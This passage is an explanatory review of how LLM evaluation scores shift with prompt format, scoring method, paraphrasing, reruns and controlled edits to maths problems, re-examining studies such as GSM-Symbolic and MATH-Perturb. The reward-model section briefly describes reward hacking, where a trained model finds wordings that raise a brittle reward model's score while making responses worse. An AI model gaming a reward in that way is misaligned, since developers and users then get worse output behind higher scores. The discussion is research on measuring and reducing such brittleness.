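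The spread depends on how many formats one tries. Sclar and colleagues often found a large spread with 10 formats, but they call it a lower bound. After testing 500 formats on 250 examples each, they estimated that using 20 formats instead of 10 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

Running every question in hundreds of formats takes a lot of compute, so the program FormatSpread uses a limited number of answers to estimate the spread, which is the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats. It uses Thompson sampling, keeping a range of plausible accuracies for each format. To find the best format, it draws a random value from each range, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions, and updates that format's range. Formats with few tests so far have wide ranges, so they still have a chance of being picked. The program finds the worst format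 the same way, using the lowest draw. In a trial with 320 formats and a limit of 51,200 answers, an average of 160 per format, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread. Sampling without regard to earlier results came within 4 points.

Chance can also inflate the spread in measured accuracy between formats. If ten formats all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on its own random set of 250 questions, the best and worst measured accuracies will differ by about 9 points on average. Using the same questions for every format removes part of this noise.

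Finding out which feature of a prompt matters requires varying the features separately. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (2025), Brucks and Toubia asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge how similar things were, and tested every combination of option order, labels, framing and justification. The models' answers depended on the order and labels of the options, and framing and justification changed the size of these biases.

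### Errors in the scoring

Some of the reported variation may come from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point out that many tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, such as "A" or "B", as the next piece of text, without ever letting it write an answer. One common kind of prompt asks for a reply like "I have chosen option B". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probability of each letter at that point may reveal little about its choice. Other scoring programs look for an exact phrase, or count matching words and so give "Fifty years" only half credit if the expected answer is "50 years".

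Hua and colleagues ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they compared probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but this is impossible, since 12 values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

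Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, showed the same improvement, so newer models are not the reason for it. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. On the MATH benchmark, the automatic scoring program recognises equivalent formulas, and its results were about as stable as the judge's, which shows that automatic scoring isn't always at fault.

A lenient judge could make a model look more stable than it is, so three students also labeled 3,600 of the answers. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. A stable average can hide changes on individual questions, because those that go from right to wrong can cancel those that go from wrong to right. According to the students' labels, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%, perhaps because Gemma-2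 was guessing on many of them.

These are worst-case figures over 12 templates. The average case follows from κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If p is the share of correct answers, then

share of template pairs that disagree = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

Across all the labeled answers, κ was 0.81, which means that two randomly chosen templates disagreed about correctness 19% as often as expected by chance. The disagreement expected by chance is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, and it is never more than one half. The two templates therefore disagreed on fewer than 10% of questions.

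The judge also made the ranking of models more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. The paper's main table gives 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three proprietary models, which were probably strong enough to rank above the others with any template.

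The objection therefore seems to explain much of the variation in overall accuracy, but it does not explain the changes on single questions. Because the 12 templates varied the text around a question, the study does not show what happens when the question itself changes.

### New words for the same question

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, did change the questions. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite three benchmarks in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but altered the sentence structure, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. They then tested 23 models, from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B. The average losses were:

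| Benchmark | Content | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia passages | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA | Clinical cases, scored out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Scoring errors probably don't explain the loss on MMLU, because the models had to pick from four lettered options before and after the edit. They may explain part of the loss on SQuAD. Synonyms lowered the 23 models' average score by 4.2 points when only an exact match counted, by 3.4 when overlapping words earned partial credit (the figure in the table), and by 1.8 when a program compared meanings. The three scales are not fully comparable, but some answers that lost credit must have been close to correct.

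A more serious doubt is whether the synonyms preserve the meaning of the questions and answers. In an example from the paper, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewriter was instructed to preserve technical terms, but it changed this answer to "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories and the new ones are not, so a student who knew the subject might well hesitate.

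The individual models' losses fit this explanation. Guessing on MMLU earns 25%, so a model can only lose its margin above that level. Qwen3-235B lost 9.4 of its 60.5 points above 25%, or 16%, and Gemma-3-1B lost 2.7 of 13.8, or 20%. Among the 21 models that scored clearly above 25%, the share lost was between 15% and 24%. If the synonyms had made one question in six unanswerable, every model would have lost about 17% of its margin, which is close to the observed losses. The losses would also fit if all the models were similarly sensitive to unfamiliar words. Someone would have to check the edited questions to tell which explanation is right.

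Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and conclude that larger models can be more fragile. The smallest models had almost no accuracy above chance to lose, which casts doubt on that conclusion. As a share of their accuracy above chance, the largest models tended to lose slightly less. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points when words were replaced with synonyms, even without this correction.

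To see whether rewording changes the ranking of models, Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that trade places)

The 23 models form 253 pairs. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 after synonym changes and 0.99 after changes to sentence structure, so one to three pairs changed order. The lowest τ was 0.87, after changes to sentence structure on both SQuAD and AMEGA, which means about 16 pairs changed order on each.

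The researchers' conclusion from this evidence that leaderboards are brittle seems too strong. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with synonyms, but the models just behind it had scored within about a point of it. With only 1,000 questions, a different sample could also reorder models that close together. The results are a good reason to ignore small gaps on a leaderboard, but they are not evidence that weak and strong models change places.

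Having people check paraphrases can remove much of the doubt about whether they keep the original meaning. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, wrote 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, had people validate the paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable of the five models, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B were more sensitive to the wording. The researchers attribute these differences more to training and reasoning than to size, but the five models differ in all three respects, so comparing them can't separate the effects.

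### Running the same prompt again

A model may also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. Kostić, Hua and Alhetelah and their colleagues used settings that remove deliberate randomness, but commercial systems can still give different answers to identical prompts. Each of these random changes adds to the flip rate, but they do not produce a consistent loss of accuracy, because changes from right to wrong are on average as common as changes from wrong to right.

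Jack and colleagues measured both kinds of change in product recommendations. They asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with web search switched on, for advice such as the best CRM (software for managing customer relations). About 20 basic questions, with roughly five variants each, produced about 6,000 runs. Another 6,000 runs repeated 50 unchanged prompts 30 times each in four settings. To compare two sets of recommended brands, A and B, they used the Jaccard similarity:

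J(A, B) = (brands in both sets) / (brands in at least one set)

Two lists of five brands that share three have a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43. The averages were:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Same prompt, models from different companies | 0.33 |
| Cosmetic rewording ("best CRM", "top CRM") | 0.288 |
| Rewording that adds a constraint ("CRM for SaaS") | 0.135 |

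If each list had ten brands, two runs of the same prompt would share about seven, and two cosmetic rewordings would share four or five. The 95% confidence interval for similarity under cosmetic rewording is 0.215 to 0.361, well below the similarity of reruns. Rewording therefore had an effect beyond the models' own randomness, though that randomness was also large. Without the reruns, a reader might have attributed all the differences between the lists to the rewording.

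The low similarity in the last row of the table is not evidence of brittleness, because someone who asks for software for a small start-up, or for a product sold in Germany, should get different advice. Jack and colleagues describe these prompts as shifting the buyer's needs, but they still use the low similarity to argue that wording, not the buyer's intent, dominates the answer. Only the cosmetic rewordings support that argument.

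The reruns did not use the same questions as the rewordings, which weakens the comparison. Recommendations may be less stable for some products than for others, and the two sets of prompts may cover different mixes of products. Each reworded prompt ran 20 times, so the data for a matched comparison should exist. All the reruns took place on one day. The researchers work for Unusual, a company that studies how AI systems recommend brands, and their paper criticises monitoring tools that other companies sell.

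Web search also makes it hard to say what caused the changes, because a new wording can bring up different web pages and the model may then respond sensibly to what it finds. Jack and colleagues favour this explanation, but the evidence from their reruns is mixed. At the higher reasoning setting, repeated runs of Claude found more similar sets of websites (0.74, against 0.63 at the lower setting), yet the recommendations were no more alike (0.59 against 0.61). More reasoning also did little to reduce the effect of rewording on GPT-5.4-mini, the only model given reworded prompts at both settings.

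Ideally, a tester reruns both versions of a prompt, because new wording can make an answer more or less random. Let p and q be the probabilities of "yes" before and after the edit. Then

disagreement between versions − average disagreement between reruns = (p − q)²

In the earlier example, where an edit lowered the probability from 95% to 85%, the two versions disagreed 18.5% of the time. Reruns disagreed 9.5% of the time for the original and 25.5% for the edited version, an average of 17.5%, so the edit added only one percentage point of disagreement. With enough runs, it is better to estimate p and q separately and compare them directly. The same approach works when harmless paraphrases are the control for edits to a person's attributes.

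### Changes inside a long answer

A single similarity score can hide an important change in a long text. Suppose a medical summary has ten parts, and a typing error in the source causes the model to reverse the conclusion in one of them. If that part changes by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other nine change by 0.02 each, the average change is only 0.068.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore compare texts part by part. They split the outputs for the original and altered inputs at punctuation marks, represent each part by a list of numbers from inside the model, and match the parts so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The matching allows for parts that have moved, merged or split. Their training penalty combines the average change with a term that depends mostly on the largest changes:

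penalty = average of dᵤ + (1/β) log Σᵤ exp(β dᵤ)

where dᵤ is the change in part u. The larger β is, the more the second term depends on the worst part alone. The distance itself may miss some errors, though, since a model can represent two opposite statements by similar numbers.

The researchers trained small summarisation models and Mistral-7B with this penalty and tested them on news and medical articles with typing errors, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases. Despite the title, their main results are averages over whole summaries, so they do not show which parts broke. The size of the change also depended heavily on the measure. When the researchers paraphrased news articles, the summaries' match with a reference summary changed by 0.6%, but the summaries of the original and paraphrased articles differed by 89% in a word-by-word comparison. Neither number measures whether the facts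 stayed the same. The new penalty did not always make the meaning more stable. Mistral-7B's summaries of medical articles changed more in meaning with it than with an older method.

### Reward models

Wording also affects reward models, which score responses and so help to train other models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models. It applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and checked whether the models still scored the better response higher. Comparing the two scores allows for changes in style. If quotation marks around a response make it slightly worse, they do the same to the other response, so the order should stay the same.

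Some of the transformations follow a fixed template, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate noise in real use, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. A third group applies to particular subjects. In RewardBench's maths problems, for example, the final answer is always in a box in the better response and under a heading in the worse one. In one case, swapping these formats lowered a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had probably relied partly on the format.

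All the models lost accuracy, and on some transformations they did worse than random guessing. Among the seven models that score one response at a time, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place on 18 of the 28 transformations.

Some of these results come from changes unlike ordinary use. The typing errors affect 30% or 50% of the words, and one transformation adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one. Paraphrases are closer to what users do. On a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the task type.

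Brittleness does more harm in a reward model than in a model that only answers questions, because training on a reward model's scores is a search for responses that score highly. Suppose a developer generates 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score measured only quality, the chosen response would be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. If the score is instead the sum of quality and an irrelevant effect of wording, and the two vary equally and independently, the chosen response will be only about 1.7 standard deviations above average in quality and equally far above average in the irrelevant effect. A model trained on such choices learns the favoured wording along with the quality. If training continues, it may find wordings that raise the score while making the responses worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

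The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to train the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a prompt x, a response y with human score s, and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimise

(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where R is the reward model's score and α, which they set to 10, is the weight of the second term. They also tried adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same human score, which helped less. The accuracies with and without the second term were:

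| Type of task | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | With penalty, original | With penalty, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on difficult chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7, a result Wu and colleagues emphasise. More than half of this reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original inputs, while accuracy on the transformed inputs rose by 3.6 points. On safety, the penalised model was less accurate both before and after the transformations, perhaps because its training data included no safety examples.

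The penalty did help with changes the model had not seen in training. On maths and code, the average loss from transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 21.9 points to 16.6, but the loss from paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 points to 5.5.

The more important test was whether the penalised reward model would choose better responses. Wu and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt and selected the one each reward model scored highest. They also trained language models on the selected responses. Llama-3-70B then compared the results and rated those from the penalised reward model better in up to 59% of cases. It still rated them better when the researchers controlled for response length. However, Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases used in training, and no people judged the responses, so the penalty may have partly favoured the kind of response that Llama-3-70B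 rates highly.

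## Controlled edits to the facts and wording of a problem

Paraphrases can reveal brittleness, but they can't show whether a model fails to update its answer when the right answer changes. To test for that, a tester has to edit the facts and know the new right answer.

### Small edits by experts

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew a dataset well made small edits to its test examples, usually changing the right answer. The edited versions of one example form its contrast set. For instance, changing "We ate spaghetti with forks" to "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" makes the last two words describe the spaghetti instead of the eating, so a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, has to attach them to a different word. These are not adversarial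 examples, because the editors did not choose edits for their effect on a model.

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested a strong model of the time. Besides the usual score, they reported consistency, the share of contrast sets on which the model gets every version right, including the original. Five of the ten results were:

| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
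| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | Timing of everyday events | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The edits did not make the tasks much harder for people. Researchers who took the test on four of the datasets scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

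The parser's scores (the UD English row) suggest that it often ignored the edited words. It was right on 65% of the original sentences and 46% of the edited ones, but on both versions in only 17% of pairs, so it got exactly one version right in 76% of pairs. A parser that always attached the phrase to the same word, regardless of the edit, would get exactly one version right in every pair. The sentiment classifier did so in only 22% of pairs.

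These models are long out of date. Like adversarial search, a contrast set also covers only a few of the possible edits, so high consistency does not show that a model is free of faults.

### The causal graph of a word problem

Gardner's experts had to work out the right answer to every edited example. In an arithmetic problem, a program can do this for any choice of numbers. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, used this fact to separate wanted responses from unwanted ones. In one of their problems, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and the question is how many he will have. They distinguish five quantities:

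- N, the numbers (12 and 13)
- O, the operations (one addition)
- S, the surface text (Mark, the trees, the backyard)
- G, the true result (25)
- R, the model's answer

The arrows that matter most are

N → G ← O, G → R, N → R, S → R

The numbers and the operation determine the true result, G, and a competent solver's answer, R, depends on them only through G. The model never sees G, so the arrow G → R means that its answer follows the true result. The arrows N → R and S → R represent shortcuts, such as a preference for answers that often appear near the number 12. Stolfo and colleagues propose the graph as a reasonable standard for judging a model. They do not claim to know how people solve such problems.

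Let P be the model's probability distribution over answers to the original problem, P′ its distribution after the researchers set the numbers to n′, and δ a distance between the two. Then

total effect of N = E δ(P, P′), with n′ drawn from all allowed numbers

direct effect of N = E δ(P, P′), with n′ drawn only from numbers that give the same result

Changing Mark's numbers to 10 and 15 keeps the result at 25. If the model's answer changes, the change cannot have come through G, so this edit measures the direct effect, which is brittleness. Changing the numbers to 12 and 20 raises the result to 32. The model's response then combines the wanted reaction to a new result with any unwanted reaction to the numbers, so this edit measures the total effect. (In the experiments, the numbers for the total effect always changed the result.)

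The first of the two distances is 1 if the most probable answer changes and 0 if it does not. The other is the relative change in confidence. With g for the old true result and g′ for the new one, it is

δ = ½ [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ]

Suppose a model gives these probabilities, and the most probable answer is correct each time:

| Numbers | True result | Probability of "25" | Probability of "32" |
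|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | 25 | 60% | 2% |
| 10 and 15 | 25 | 40% | 2% |
| 12 and 20 | 32 | 5% | 50% |

By the first distance, the direct effect is 0 and the total effect is 1, as they should be. The relative change in confidence is 0.08 for the edit to 10 and 15, and 17.5 for the edit to 12 and 20. The second figure is large because the formula divides by small probabilities. If "32" had started at 0.02% instead of 2%, the same edit would have scored about 1,255. The ratio of the total effect to the direct effect on this scale can therefore be very large without meaning much in practice.

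The direct effect does not always come from a spurious correlation. Many people would also be surer of 10 + 15 than of 12 + 13, because the first sum is easier. The graph has no separate arrow for difficulty, so the direct effect includes it.

To test the effect of the wording, the researchers replaced the whole story with another one. They measured the direct effect of the surface text by using a story with the same operation and numbers, such as one about pages in a book, and the total effect of the text by using a story that calls for a different operation. They could not measure the effect of the operation alone, because turning an addition into a subtraction always changes some words too, so they compared the two effects of the text instead.

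### Results for early GPT and LLaMA models

Stolfo and colleagues used 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three, and generated 500 pairs of problems per template for each kind of edit. They tested thirteen GPT-type models, ranging from a reduced GPT-2 to four versions of GPT-3, and later tested LLaMA in three sizes and Alpaca, which is based on LLaMA. They had to approximate some effects for GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface restricted what they could measure.

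In models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), edits that kept the correct result the same changed the model's answer almost as often as edits that altered the correct result. When measured by the models' confidence, the total effect was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J-6B and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX-20B. These models shifted some probability towards the right answer, but seldom enough to make it the most probable one.

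The best GPT-3 model, Davinci-003, behaved very differently on problems with two numbers. It changed its answer after 17% of the number edits that left the correct answer unchanged. The total effect was about 84 points higher, so it must have changed its answer after nearly every edit that altered the correct answer. On problems with three numbers, however, it changed its answer after 87% of the edits that left the correct answer unchanged.

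Inaccuracy alone would produce the same apparent collapse in robustness. If a model is right 91% of the time and its wrong answers never match, it will give different answers on 17% of pairs of problems with the same correct answer. If it is right 36% of the time, it will do so on 87%. The test also scored the number the model would produce immediately, without written working, which makes adding three numbers harder. Models that write out their steps may behave differently.

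Size and training both seemed to matter, but the experiments could not isolate their effects. The gap between total and direct effects grew with size among the LLaMA models, yet it was larger for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (9.0 points) than for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX (5.2). Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of that LLaMA model, changed its answer less often after both kinds of edit. This made it more stable but less sensitive, and its gap was almost the same (9.5 points).

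### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, brought the same kind of edit to models that write out their reasoning. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems mentioned earlier, into templates with variable names and numbers. From each template they generated 50 new problems, which gave them 50 complete test sets of 100 questions. In a separate experiment they added a clause that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. Some of their results for 25 models were:

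| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Most models did worse on the new problems than on the originals, so Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. They also proposed a broader explanation, that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data.

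Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) soon challenged the paper's statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% on only 100 original problems is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 93%, so its fall to 82.1% could be chance. They tested each model separately, counting a difference as significant if one that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better.

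Even this count of four significant differences may be too high, because two of them, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, may result from copying errors in Mirzadeh and colleagues' table. In the table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have identical averages and standard deviations on the new problems, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The same is true of Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version, which differ by 13 points on the originals.

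A set of 100 problems is too small to detect a modest difference, so finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that there is none. When Ivanova and colleagues analyzed seven models from separate families together, they did find some evidence of an overall decline. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error-bar formulas tend to understate uncertainty on benchmarks this small.

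A second dispute concerned the variation in scores between the 50 test sets. Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues considered such variation surprising in a model that understood the problems. But a model with an 82% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points on sets of 100 by chance alone. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the variation is normal, since models make arithmetic slips as people do.

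That seems right as a reply to the claim about understanding, but it does not show that the models are robust. Each set contains one problem from each template. If Phi-3.5-mini had always solved the same 82 templates and failed the other 18, it would have scored the same on all 50 sets. Its score varied, which means that changing the names and numbers often changed whether it solved a problem.

### The reply, and a re-analysis

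In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported their own test, in which the decline was significant for the great majority of models. They treated the original score as exact and compared the 50 new scores with it. The average of 50 scores has a standard error of about half a point, so Phi-3.5-mini's difference of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors. They conceded that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they did not think extensive statistical testing would add much to the paper.

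Another comparison of the same data avoids both extremes by testing whether the score on the original problems could be one more draw from the same distribution as the 50 new scores. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.75 standard deviations above the average of its new scores, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Phi-2's is 3.3 standard deviations above, which is very unlikely to be chance. By this comparison, some models really did better on the original problems, but the evidence for others is weak.

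Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and reached a similar conclusion. Their analysis allows for the fact that some templates are harder than others:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b V + c γ + u

V is 1 for a new problem and 0 for an original, so b measures the effect of the changes. u is the difficulty of the template, and γ measures how large the numbers in the problem are. Without γ, the effect of the changes was significant for 8 of the 20 models, before correcting for the number of models tested.

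γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text. For Mark's trees it is log 12 + log 13, or about 2.2, and it would rise by 2 if each number had one more digit. Długosz and colleagues found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals. When they controlled for γ, the effect of the changes was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed the same mismatch in a published template. The original problem has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500. They estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points, even if it used the right operations every time. For Llama3-8b-instruct the estimate was only 0.8 points.

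Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice of numbers by pointing out that Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly when addition is the whole task. This defense is fair for those two models but does not cover weaker ones such as Phi-2.

Długosz and colleagues looked for other causes by changing the worked examples in the prompt for the eight affected models. When Phi-2 wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, the effect disappeared, so its main problem was probably calculation. Gemma-2b improved when the examples listed all the given quantities first, perhaps because it had trouble tracking what each number referred to. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data. These diagnoses are tentative, because an effect can also lose statistical significance when the estimate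 becomes noisier. All the models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

The statistical objections do not apply to the results with an added clause, where Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem that lacked the clause did not generally help.

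Such clauses may not really be irrelevant. Another of the problems is to find how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins, if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The donation doesn't affect the expected answer, but a reader might reasonably wonder why it is in the question, and the word "if" makes it sound like a condition.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers work, had not released the problems with added clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. On all 945, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept only 117. It kept a clause about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order, but rejected one stating that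 some of a basketball player's three-point shots later counted as two-pointers. On the 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

The choice of clauses may have caused much of the original decline in GPT-4o, though not necessarily in the smaller models. The post tested the version of GPT-4o that was available when the original paper came out, and its performance also recovered without the doubtful clauses. The post draws a slightly different conclusion, that the original observations were valid in 2024 but no longer describe the best models.

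With 117 problems, the uncertainty is about 4 points either way, so the test can rule out a fall of 30 points but not one of 3. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both judged the clauses and often disagreed. One kept 12% of them and the other 36%, although accuracy held up on either selection. A more serious problem is that both judges are language models. If they call a clause ambiguous when it would mislead them, the filter removes the cases where models fail. Human judges could settle this, but someone would first have to decide how literally a solver should read a badly written question.

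### Edits that change the method

Changing only the numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it, so a model that has memorised the method can still succeed. To remove this advantage, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and had doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds write two altered versions of each. The original method still solves one version, while the other looks almost as similar to the original problem but needs a different and harder method. Both versions have a different answer from the original.

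For example, one problem is to find the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, three presenters are chosen in order, and the problem is to find the chance that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which leaves 20 of 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three are consecutive" and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 repeated trials.

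Some of the results for 18 models were:

| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Edits that keep the solution method the same lowered the best models' accuracy only slightly. MetaMath-13B is a clear case of memorisation. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's training set, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set.

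The fall in the last column is harder to interpret because the new problems are more difficult by design. Without scores from people or from unrelated problems of equal difficulty, we cannot tell how much of the fall comes from models failing to notice the edit. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation, such as keeping an assumption that the edit had removed. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could mislead it on the harder version.

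Ismailov and Asanova found the same kind of failure in mid-2025 models, which often solved the familiar programming exercise instead of the reversed one. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites another benchmark with altered key conditions, on which models also recited solutions to simple tasks. So models still failed to respond to important edits after their sensitivity to new names and numbers had faded, which was already negligible in GPT-4o. The evidence for this failure ends in 2025, and the models tested now have much stronger successors. Repeating *MATH-Perturb* on current models would show whether the failure persists, ideally with new problems, since the originals have been public since February 2025.

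### Questions without a formula for the answer

Unlike a set of paraphrases, a known causal graph lets the tester compute the right answer after any edit, so thousands of pairs of original and edited problems need no human labels. It also lets the tester hold the right answer fixed while changing everything else, which separates brittleness from the way a good model should respond when the right answer changes.

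For open-ended questions, no formula gives how much the answer should change when a fact changes. Suppose someone asks whether to rent a flat that costs £900 a month, is near work and faces a noisy street. If the rent rises to £950, the flat becomes a worse bargain, but how much the advice should change depends on the person's income and how much they value a short walk to work, and the question may not mention either.

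The facts in such a question are also evidence about one another. A higher rent may suggest that the flat is larger or in better condition, and a sensible adviser might take that into account, whereas changing 12 trees to 10 gives no information about how many Mark plants. An arrow from the rent to the advice could therefore represent a useful inference or an unwanted shortcut, and the tester would have to decide which inferences to allow before calling any response brittle.

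A partial graph can still support a weaker test. If the question states the flat's size and condition, a higher rent should not make the advice more favourable, whatever the person's income. This is a directional test like those of Ribeiro and colleagues, and it requires knowing only the sign of one effect. It can detect a response in the wrong direction, but not one that is ten times too strong.

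## Swapping a person's attributes in medical and social decisions

Decisions about people, such as whether to hire an applicant, resemble the question about the flat because no formula gives the right answer. But the tester can often say that one fact, such as the applicant's race, should make no difference. Social scientists have long tested employers and landlords this way, by sending out applications that differ only in an attribute such as race and comparing the replies.

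Garg and colleagues applied the idea to text classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019). They reported that classifiers meant to flag abusive comments rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as not toxic. In later audits, researchers describe a person to a language model, ask it for a decision, and change the person's sex, race, age or manner of writing.

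### Loans, visas and job offers

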